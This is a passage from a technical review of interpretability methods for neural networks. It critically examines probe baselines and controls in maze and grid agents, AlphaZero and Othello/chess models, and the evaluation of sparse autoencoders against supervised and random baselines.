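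Bush calls the evidence from the weights inconclusive. The weights might evaluate actions with respect to a goal, or they might strengthen simple habits, such as approaching coal when it is visible. Bush favours the second reading and describes the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes. That seems a fair summary of the transplants and is more cautious than the conclusion from the probes. Bush found only sets of weights tied to particular tasks, and a common mechanism that could be aimed at any target would be much stronger evidence of an explicit goal.

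### A probe that learns the maze

The Craftax probes were compared with too strong an alternative, while in the ant maze all the alternatives scored the same. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach whatever goal position they received as input. The main robot, the ant, has four legs and an observation of 29 numbers, two of which give its position. The researchers supplied the goal in different forms and tested how well each form captured distances within the maze. They were therefore studying a policy input whose contents they knew, rather than a representation inside the network.

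A natural test is to train a probe to predict the number of steps to the goal. In the large ant maze, a multilayer probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether its input was the raw goal's two coordinates, a fixed random projection of them, or a representation that another network had learned specifically to capture distances. If the researchers had tested only the learned representation, the score would have looked like proof that learning had succeeded.

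The scores are so similar because the maze never changes. The distance between two positions is therefore a fixed function of those positions, and a strong probe can learn it from training examples as long as the representation distinguishes one goal from another. Even an arbitrary number for each position would be enough, because the probe could memorise the distances for each number, in effect storing the map of the maze in its own weights. Using a weaker probe did not solve the problem. With a bilinear probe, which multiplies the state and goal inputs together, a random projection with 256 numbers scored higher than the raw goal, although the projection contains no information that the raw goal lacks. Sakib and colleagues relate the problem to control tasks, which also test how much a probe can learn by itself.

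### Reading distances without fitting anything

Their alternative was to read the distances directly. They chose landmarks a₁ to a_K in the maze and described each goal g by its distance from every landmark, so that φ_i(g) = d(a_i, g). For a robot at position s, they then estimated the distance to the goal as

d̂(s, g) = min over i of [d(a_i, s) + φ_i(g)]

Each sum is the length of a route from s to the goal through one landmark. It is never less than the shortest distance, and it equals that distance when the landmark is on a shortest path. In a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 10, for example, a robot might be on square 3 and its goal on square 7. A landmark on square 0 gives 3 + 7 = 10, and one on square 5 gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the minimum is 4, the true distance. If every square is a landmark, the estimate is always exact, which Sakib and colleagues confirmed to within rounding error.

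This method, called min-plus decoding, does not learn from examples, so it cannot memorise the maze. When the researchers replaced the distances with random numbers that still identified each goal, the correlation between the decoded and true distance rankings was only 0.004. However, the method requires knowing what every number in the representation is supposed to mean. A researcher could not apply it to the hidden layer of an ordinary policy network, where those meanings are what the researcher is trying to find.

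Sakib and colleagues had a measure of quality that did not depend on a probe, so they could test whether quality affected the robot's success. In the large maze, the robot reached 30.0 per cent of its goals with exact distances as the goal input, 32.2 per cent with the learned representation and 31.9 per cent with random numbers. These differences were well within the variation between training runs. In another test, they added noise until the representation ranked the most distant goals in roughly reverse order. Success fell by 6.4 percentage points under one training algorithm and 5.1 under another, and neither fall was statistically distinguishable from zero.

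Sakib and colleagues infer that the agents extract little from the goal input beyond the goal's identity. But the policy network may instead compute the distances itself and use them. It has three hidden layers, and the multilayer probe's results show that a network can learn the distances from a random projection. The experiment therefore shows only that the agent does not need to be given the distances.

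The way the network combines its inputs also matters. When both the policy and the network that estimates future reward received the goal through an attention mechanism, exact distances raised success to 63.2 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for the learned representation. An agent may therefore be unable to use information that is present until its architecture changes. Adding a random code for the robot's position, instead of the goal's, also raised success by about 40 points. The network evidently benefited from a more distinguishable form of the robot's position, although two coordinates in the observation already specified it.

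### How powerful a probe should be

The ant maze example shows that a powerful probe can compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network's activations. A weak probe can miss a property that the network does represent, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, this shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the two kinds of probe by their selectivity, the margin by which each does better on the real task than on a control task:

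Gap = selectivity of the non-linear probe − selectivity of the linear probe

A negative gap, such as the −21.5 points for the ELMo probes described earlier, suggests that the extra capacity went into spurious patterns.

Results differ in other networks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. In one case, two simple readouts had the correct answer among their ten best guesses about 8 per cent of the time. A two-layer probe reached 91 per cent, against 35 per cent on its control task, so the information was present in a non-linear form. In other cases the vectors worked, but none of the decoders, including the two-layer probe, could recover the answer. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), by contrast, adding a hidden layer to the probe made little difference on one network trained on a simple formal task, where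 the linear probe scored 0.961 and the non-linear one 0.969.

No single probe capacity suits all of these networks, which is a reason to report both linear and non-linear probes along with their controls. But a gap in accuracy between the two probes is evidence of a non-linear code only if the linear probe could have expressed the answer, which it could not in the grid-world study.

### A language model's map of a grid

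In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out part of their plan for Project Telos. Their agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, some fully open and some like mazes. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each move.

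The researchers recorded activations at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning began. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so anything their activations reveal about the grid must have come from earlier in the text. The probe received the activations h together with the coordinates x and y of one cell, and had to label that cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding (a filler for smaller grids). Applying it to every cell produced what the researchers call a cognitive map. Arghal and colleagues give these accuracies on a conference poster:

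| Grid size | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer probe | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Linear probe | 20.3% | 28.7% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 39.1% |

They conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But the linear probe's score for label c is

score_c = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

The activations and the coordinates enter as separate terms, so the probe cannot use the coordinates to select the part of h that describes a given cell. The boundary between any two labels is a straight line across the grid, which the activations can shift but not rotate. The probe can therefore divide a grid into at most five regions with straight edges, and it could not reproduce a maze even if h had a separate direction for the contents of every cell. A separate linear probe for each cell, with only h as its input, would be a fair test.

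Another result from the same study fits this explanation. When Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the distance to the goal, which involves no coordinates, the two-layer probe's advantage largely disappeared. Its average error before reasoning was 3.16 steps, against 3.40 for the linear probe, but the linear probe explained slightly more of the variance (R² of 0.42 against 0.40).

The figure of about 70 per cent also needs a comparison. In the smallest grids, the two-layer probe correctly labelled 83 per cent of walls, 52 per cent of open cells and almost every agent and goal. These figures and the overall accuracy of 72.4 per cent imply that about 29 of the 49 cells were walls. Always answering "wall" would then score about 59 per cent, far more than the linear probe's 20.3. The example grids in the prompt have an outer ring of walls. If the test grids do too, the ring accounts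 for 24 of the 49 cells, and a rule that ignores the activations and labels the ring as wall and everything inside it as open would be right in about 42 cells, or 86 per cent.

The activations still carry some information about the grid, including the approximate position of the goal. The probe seems to trade overall accuracy for finding the rare labels. In the largest grids it labelled the goal cell correctly 87 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent of the cells it labelled as goals really were, or about twelve "goals" per grid. Its single most likely goal cell is more informative. That cell was correct in 80 per cent of the smallest grids and 20 per cent of the largest. In the largest grids it was on average 2.33 steps from the true goal, whereas two randomly chosen cells inside such a grid are about nine steps apart.

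The study reports no control task and no random-network baseline. The researchers could add a control like the one in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* by exchanging the labels at each coordinate between grids of the same size, so that a probe could learn only how often each cell is a wall. A random-network baseline would also be useful, because even untrained attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones.

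### Decoding before and after the reasoning

After the model wrote its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The probe's recall for the goal dropped from 83 to 56 per cent and its precision from 15 to 4 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model replaces a broad representation of the grid with the information needed for the next move.

They found a similar change with a second decoder, a four-layer transformer that predicts the agent's next ten moves. After reasoning, its accuracy on the first move rose from 40.3 to 53.9 per cent, but the share of cases in which it got the first four moves right fell from 13 to 9 per cent. The decoder outputs all ten moves at once because a decoder given its own earlier predictions could build a plausible route step by step. This precaution is sensible, but a four-layer network could still compute a route from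 an encoded map, in which case the plan would exist only in the decoder.

The baseline for these predictions was random guessing, which gets all four moves right 0.4 per cent of the time. Agents often keep going in one direction, so a better baseline would decode only the first move and predict it for all four. Before reasoning, this would match the decoder's 13 per cent if about a third of the routes began with four identical moves. After reasoning, the first move was easier to decode, so this baseline should have scored about 17 per cent on the same routes, but the decoder scored only 9. Repeated moves alone therefore don't easily explain both results, and some information about later moves may have been harder to read after reasoning. The model can attend to the grid in its prompt at any time, so it doesn't need to store a full map or plan in these three tokens.

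### Whether decoded beliefs explain the agent's errors

If the decoded map matches the agent's internal map, some of the agent's bad moves may make sense given the errors in that map. Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the true grid and the best moves on the map decoded before reasoning.

| Grid size | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
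| Moves that are optimal on the true grid | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Moves that are optimal on the decoded map | 90.1% | 88.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Errors on the true grid that are optimal on the decoded map | 48.3% | 42.4% | 74.2% | 64.5% | 60.1% |

The last row averages 57.9 per cent, and Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of the agent's failures to inaccurate beliefs. But some wrong moves will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. A map with the agent and goal in random places usually makes one or two of the four moves optimal, so it would match between 25 and 50 per cent of errors. The researchers could measure the effect of chance more precisely by shifting the agent and goal from their true positions by the same distances as the probe's errors, but in random directions.

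The first two rows are a more serious problem for this explanation. If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but it predicts them worse at every grid size, sometimes only slightly. The researchers also counted moves that look wrong on the decoded map but are right on the true grid. In the smallest grids, these make up about 8.6 per cent of all moves, while errors that the decoded map explains make up only 1.3 per cent. In the largest grids, each kind makes up about 13 per cent. The probe's own mistakes could produce much of this pattern even if the model has no mistaken beliefs.

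Arghal and colleagues point out that choosing a single cell for the agent and another for the goal discards the probe's uncertainty. On their poster, the decoded maps account for more of the agent's moves when they consider the ten most likely positions instead of one. Some increase is inevitable, because more moves lead towards at least one of the positions when there are more of them. A comparison with the same number of random positions near the true ones would show how much of the increase comes from the activations.

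Some errors may not come from mistaken beliefs about the grid. In grids with a key that had no use, the agent still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves led towards it. An accurate map would not prevent these errors, because the agent was moving towards the key's actual location.

The researchers also tested whether the activations control the agent's moves. They took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. They copied activations at the probed tokens and at the grid tokens, in an early, a middle and a late layer. The chosen move never changed in 456 attempts when they copied one layer at a time, but it always changed when they copied all layers together. In a control where both grids required the same move,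 the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the relevant information is spread across layers, which is plausible. But replacing the grid's activations in every layer is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid as input, so its success is weak evidence about where the model stores its map. In the middle layer before reasoning, the probe decoded the map but the intervention failed. The map there may be one of several copies, or a by-product that the model does not need because it can read the grid again while it reasons.

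## Chess and Othello networks: features compared with a known board

The rules of chess and Othello determine the exact position after every move, so researchers can label every square without error, which makes these games attractive for checking interpretability methods. But the board is ground truth about the game, not about how a network encodes it. A network may encode a white knight on f3 as "white knight on f3", as "my knight on f3", or only through the squares the knight attacks. All three descriptions are correct, yet a probe for one can fail on a network that uses another. In Othello, whether linear probes could recover the board depended on which of two equally correct sets of labels researchers used.

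### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games as training data. Its neural network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search uses both outputs to choose a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies the network without the search. The network has 20 convolutional blocks, and each block outputs 16,384 activations, arranged in 256 channels of 8 by 8.

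The researchers took some of their labels from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They also wrote 116 functions, such as one that checks whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every block and at many points in AlphaZero's training. A penalty set most of each probe's weights to zero. They scored the probes by R² for numerical concepts and by 2 × accuracy − 1 for yes-or-no concepts, so guessing scored zero on both.

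They compared these probes with probes on the network's input, on the untrained network and on random labels. Many concepts scored low on all three baselines and much higher in the trained network, so the network had made these concepts more accessible. The Craftax probes could not show this because their raw-observation baseline was already so accurate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer preprint of the same study, reports an R² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation from the tenth block onwards, after 64,000 of the million training steps. A second training run produced similar results.

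Some concepts could not be decoded, and many of these involved pawns. One possible reason is the penalty on the probe's weights. Suppose a channel marks the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it, but the probe keeps weights only for the squares where 80 per cent of these captures happen. In a balanced test set, the probe correctly classifies 80 per cent of the positive cases and all the negative ones. Its accuracy is therefore 90 per cent and its score is 0.8, even though the channel contains the answer in every position.

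A probe can also score low because the label is a poor standard. Stockfish's evaluation is one engine's judgement of a position rather than a fact about the board, and McGrath and colleagues call their choice of it arbitrary. They examined the positions where the probe for this evaluation made its largest errors, about 15 of 30,000 in the test set. In twelve of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all twelve Black's queen could be taken.

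The researchers suggest that this reflects a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network accounts for the captures still to come. If they are right, some of the probe's "errors" are more informative about what AlphaZero computes than a perfect score would have been.

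Some concepts were easier to decode from early blocks than from later ones, including Stockfish's measures of threats and "imbalance", its adjustment for the combination of pieces each side has. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or convert it to a non-linear form. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from six Stockfish concepts, imbalance received almost no weight. This fits the probe results, but it is still a correlation between labels and outputs, and the study did not edit any activations.

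Editing a chess position to change only one concept would be difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from an attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so the edit would change two concepts at once. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may produce values that no real position would.

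### Patterns found without labels

The same researchers also used an unsupervised method, non-negative matrix factorisation. They recorded one block's activations for 10,000 positions and arranged them in a matrix Z, with a row for each square of each position and a column for each channel. They then approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

Z ≈ ΩF, with every entry of Ω and F at least zero

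Each of the 36 rows of F is a factor, a pattern across the 256 channels. Ω gives the strength of each factor on each square. Unlike a typical sparse autoencoder, this method has far fewer factors than channels, so it produces a compressed summary and cannot separate many overlapping features.

The 20 blocks yielded 720 factors, and the researchers could interpret some of the early ones. In the first block, one factor marked squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares in one diagonal direction. The moves extended further in later blocks, as expected, because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. This agrees with the probes, whose scores for threats rose over the same early blocks. A factor in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

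Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues say they may have used the wrong number of factors, or that activations in later blocks may no longer correspond to squares. Some factors may also be too complex to understand without reference to earlier blocks. The probes were also least informative there, since most of their scores had levelled off or fallen by the tenth block. Both methods therefore reveal little about what the second half of the network computes. Interpretations of the readable factors are also provisional, because the researchers named the factors by looking at examples and did not measure how often the names were right.

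### Teaching discovered concepts to grandmasters

People can only name a factor using concepts they already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that chess players might not have, and tested them by teaching them to players instead of naming them.

They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences it considered worse. Let z⁺_t and z⁻_t be the network's activations after t moves of the better and the worse sequence. The concept is the sparsest vector v that scores the better sequence at least as high at every step:

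minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for all t

The inequality needs a positive margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that the better sequence avoids.

The researchers then searched for other positions in which the same vector separated the better sequence from a worse one. To find out whether these positions shared something learnable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

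A further filter kept a concept only if vectors from AlphaZero's games reconstructed v with less error than vectors from human games, for every number of vectors tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both filters.

The student learned more from a concept's positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, it also improved more on random positions when it had trained on the concept's positions, so part of the benefit seems general, perhaps because the selected positions are better teaching material.

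Four leading grandmasters then took part in a study. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
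|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number gains consistent with these counts would have a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation.

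The study also had no control group. A grandmaster who studies a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may learn to expect unusual moves in general rather than learn the particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. The researchers could test it by having other grandmasters study the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles.

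Teaching is still useful alongside the other checks because nobody has to find the right name for the concept. One grandmaster improved from 0 to 2 out of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues could describe only loosely. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then later gives up its queen for two lesser pieces. In another, it prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Successful teaching would show that the positions share a learnable pattern, but not that the network uses v as a single unit when it chooses a move.

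### "Black" and "white", "mine" and "theirs"

Othello-GPT is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in 20 million synthetic Othello games. The training data listed only the moves, not the state of the board, and the model received no reward for winning. Each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so the games contained no strategy. To predict legal moves reliably, the model needs to keep track of the discs, which change colour when the opponent encloses them.

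*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) summarises what probes found in the Othello model. Li and colleagues could recover the board with a non-linear probe, and the model appeared to store it in a non-linear form. Nanda and colleagues later found a closely related linear representation by labelling discs according to whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether they were black or white. In a chess model trained on transcripts, linear probes likewise succeeded for "mine" and "theirs" but not for white and black.

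A simplified example shows how this can happen. For one occupied square, let m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p = +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × p

Suppose the network stores m and p along two directions at right angles, so that h = m·u + p·v. If all four combinations of m and p are equally common, knowing either value alone does not help to predict the colour:

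| Player to move | Disc belongs to | m | p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe adds weighted values of m and p, but the colour depends on their product. No straight boundary can classify all four cases correctly, and a probe trained by logistic regression ends up with both weights at zero, which is no better than guessing. A non-linear probe can multiply the two values and classify every case correctly. A linear probe for m is also always right, because the network stores the board linearly, so the false negative from the linear probe for colour is due entirely to the choice of label.

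Training separate probes for Black's turns and White's turns would have exposed the problem, but checking the labels "black" and "white" against the board would not, because the labels were accurate throughout. In the example, each separate probe predicts the colour perfectly, but the two probes' weights have opposite signs. This would suggest that the network encodes ownership relative to the player about to move, which is convenient for a model of Othello because the same rules then determine the legal moves for both sides.

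The problem also affects how people interpret features that an autoencoder finds without labels. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent in the chess model that was active for a knight on e2 when Black was about to move and for a knight on e7 when White was. The latent may represent a single fact, an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back row, but labels for fixed squares make it seem to mix two unrelated facts.

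AlphaZero's designers avoided part of this difficulty by always presenting the board from the perspective of the player to move. Researchers studying the models trained on game transcripts had to discover the right perspective themselves.

### Two scores for a sparse autoencoder

After linear probes had recovered the board state from the networks' activations, Karvonen and colleagues used the board to evaluate sparse autoencoders. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from the sixth of eight layers. They used only activations from just before White's move, when labelling pieces "mine" or "yours" is equivalent to labelling them white or black.

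For chess, they defined a yes-or-no property for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, giving 768 properties. For Othello there were 128. A latent counts as active if its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The researchers measured how well an active latent predicts a property with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Their first measure, coverage, takes the best latent i and threshold t for every property g in the set G, and averages the scores:

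Coverage = (1 / |G|) × Σ_g max over i and t of F1(latent i at threshold t, g)

The other measure, board reconstruction, allows latents to work together. The researchers first found every latent that had a precision of at least 0.95 for some property in 1,000 games. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever at least one of its latents was active. They then calculated the F1 score of the predicted pieces for each position x and averaged over all positions in the test set D:

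Reconstruction = (1 / |D|) × Σ_x F1(predicted pieces, true pieces)

If a position has ten pieces to find and the rule predicts nine, eight of them correctly, the F1 score is 16/19, or 0.84.

The two measures can differ widely for the same autoencoder. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in four of ten positions. One latent is active only in the two of those four where there is also a pawn on e4, and another is active only in the other two, where the king has castled. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score, and therefore the coverage for this property, is only 0.67. The reconstruction rule still correctly places the knight in all four positions.

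The best results show the same pattern:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix to the same paper gives lower figures for the chess autoencoders, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The methods rank in the same order in both sets of figures. The autoencoders found much of the board without labels, but few latents matched a single piece on a single square.

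Karvonen and colleagues infer that the autoencoders do not capture all the information in the activations. The gap between the probe and autoencoder scores may also come partly from the scoring method. A probe can combine all 512 activations, whereas coverage scores one latent at a time and reconstruction excludes any latent with precision below 0.95. For the property "the player can give check", reconstruction was only 0.27 because few latents met that requirement. A probe trained on the autoencoder's output would show how much information the autoencoder loses.

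The new scores showed differences that the usual ones did not. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents performed equally well on sparsity and on how well the model predicted moves from their reconstructions, but the larger ones scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction.

### Where the scores can mislead

The researchers excluded pieces that had not left their starting squares. Most pieces are still in place early in a game, so one can predict much of the board from the move number. Counting these pieces raised the reconstruction score of an autoencoder trained on the first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board. The same concern applies to other probing studies.

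Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for strategy, and these results depend heavily on the random-network baseline. The table gives F1 scores for linear probes and coverage for autoencoders:

| Property of the position | Probe, trained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Probe, random network | Autoencoder, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
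| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| The player attacks two major pieces at once | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The autoencoder's score of 0.96 for the queen looks excellent until one sees 0.93 for a network that has learned nothing. Queens tend to disappear as the game goes on, so the move number is again a good clue. The score of 0.54 for giving check is barely above the baseline too. A latent that is active in every position has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share p of positions where the property holds. Its F1 score is therefore

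F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If a player can give check in about 35 per cent of positions, this useless latent scores 0.52.

The probe for the double attack scored only 0.68, so we can't tell from the board labels whether the autoencoder missed a feature or the network has no clear linear representation of it. Piece positions are a much better standard. A probe finds them with a score of 0.98 in the trained chess network and only 0.26 in the random one, so the trained network clearly represents them in a form an autoencoder could find. In language models, where there is no board to supply the labels, Makelov and colleagues used supervised dictionaries as the standard.

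### When a linear probe succeeds on random features

Random networks can score higher than 0.26. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses the theory of random features to show that, under certain mathematical conditions, a linear probe can recover a variable from a random network with as little error as desired if the network is wide enough. The probe is then accurate because the network has many features, even though the network has learned nothing about the variable.

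They tested this by passing two variables through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small neural network. With random weights, about 100 hidden units were enough for a linear probe to recover both variables almost perfectly. The chess model has 512 activations per layer, yet probes recovered little of the board from its untrained version. Working out a position from a list of moves is presumably much harder than recovering two smooth variables. The theory therefore doesn't undermine the probes for pieces, but it is another reason to measure the random baseline for each property.

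Kutluozen and colleagues also define a stricter kind of linear representation, which they call a linear world model. Let z be the standardised variables and f the activations. Then

f = Wz + μ + ε

where W is a matrix, μ is a constant and ε is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with z. A linear probe can succeed however large the remainder is, provided that some direction gives access to z. A linear world model requires the remainder to be small compared with Wz, so that the variables account for most of the variance in the activations.

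To measure this, the researchers reverse the probe and predict the activations from the variables:

R²_rev = variance of Wz / (variance of Wz + variance of ε)

With 1,024 hidden units, this score was 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights to output the variables, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for a random network. However, a linear probe was practically perfect on all three.

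They prove that the reverse score can't exceed the share of variance in the activations' leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance), counting as many components as there are independent variables. They suggest dividing the score by this maximum to compare networks. In the random network, the two leading components had 25 per cent of the variance, so its score of about 0.2 was about 80 per cent of the maximum. The low score therefore mainly reflects how widely the random network spreads its variance, and the corrected score separates the two kinds of network much less clearly than the original score does.

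Another test by Kutluozen and colleagues trains a probe under one set of conditions and applies it under another. In the simulation, this test also became less useful as networks got wider, because random networks scored nearly as well as trained ones. They describe all their tests as necessary conditions, so the tests can rule out a linear world model but not establish one. They also tested six pretrained vision models on images generated from known variables. These models had more structure than a random network but fell well short of a linear world model.

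This definition is too strict to be a good test of whether a network represents something it needs. In the earlier example, the goal variable accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, so its reverse score is 0.01 even if the policy depends entirely on it. Similarly, one piece on one square of a chessboard can't dominate the activations, because the network also has to represent the rest of the board.

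The reverse score may be more useful for interpreting disagreements between probes and autoencoders, since it could identify the low-variance variables that an autoencoder is likely to miss. Researchers could test this on the pieces in chess and Othello by checking whether autoencoders most often miss the properties with the lowest reverse scores.

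## Language models: sparse autoencoders compared with supervised and random baselines

Most systematic tests of sparse autoencoders use language models, where labels can't be taken from the state of a game board. In these tests, supervised methods have usually outperformed sparse autoencoders, and autoencoders with partly random weights have scored nearly as well as trained ones on several standard metrics.

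Some of these lessons hold for any network, including policy networks. A search through thousands of latents can find a good match by luck, and a score means little without knowing what a useless autoencoder would get. But few studies have tested whether autoencoders trained on policy networks also do worse than probes, or are also hard to tell from random ones. The results could differ from those for language models in either direction, because policy networks are usually much smaller, many of their variables are continuous, and a game's designer can label every frame.

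### A supervised dictionary for one task

Makelov and colleagues proposed judging an autoencoder against a dictionary of features that researchers first build from labels and test. They used the two-name task described earlier, in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced this ability to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads use three attributes: the name that appears once (IO), the repeated name (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos).

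For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed one vector from labelled sentences, for example

u_IO=Mary = average activation when IO is Mary − average activation over all sentences

They then approximated the activation for any sentence as

â = overall average + u_IO + u_S + u_Pos

This dictionary had to pass three tests before it could serve as a standard. The first two are the tests of reconstructions described earlier: â had to be both sufficient and necessary for the model's preference for the correct name. For the third, control, they edited one attribute by swapping its vector:

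a_new = a − u_IO=John + u_IO=Mary

After the edit, the model should predict the same next word as it does when given activations from a sentence that really has Mary in that role. Makelov and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that the supervised edits produced this match in over 80 per cent of cases. The tests were demanding enough that the choice of attributes mattered, since not every set of attributes approximates the activations well.

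An autoencoder can be evaluated with the same tests even if it doesn't contain the same vectors. In the control test, an algorithm receives two sentences that differ in one attribute. It edits the first sentence's activation to bring it as close as possible to the second's, by removing latents that are active on the first sentence and adding latents that are active on the second. It can choose different latents for each pair, and the latents don't need labels. In the main comparison, the algorithm was limited to one removal and one addition, as in a supervised edit.

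Counting changes isn't enough, however. An autoencoder with a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes could change IO by swapping one latent, but the swap would overwrite S and Pos as well. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each removed latent contributed. For a latent with strength f_j and direction d_j, where b is the constant offset, the contribution is

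weight_j = f_j d_j · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

The weights add up to 1. If the three supervised vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, a supervised edit would remove a weight of 1/3, while the combined latent would have a weight of 1.

The results depended on the type of autoencoder. In the preprint, standard autoencoders were worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. In the published version, Makelov and colleagues found that gated and TopK autoencoders trained on sentences from the task were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially when the algorithm could choose latents freely. Standard autoencoders did worse when trained on general text than when trained on the task.

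### Supervised features and probe directions

It would be simpler to train a probe and look for a latent that points the same way. But a latent's direction describes what a feature adds to the activations, whereas a probe's weights describe how best to read the feature off, and the two can differ even when both are perfect. Suppose that a layer has two activations,

h = (s + 3n, n)

where s = ±1 is the feature and n is unrelated noise. The feature changes only the first activation, so the ideal latent has the direction (1, 0). The ideal probe has the weights (1, −3), because h₁ − 3h₂ = s exactly. The cosine between them is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so a researcher who demanded a close match would reject a perfect latent. The supervised dictionary finds (1, 0), because the noise disappears from the averages.

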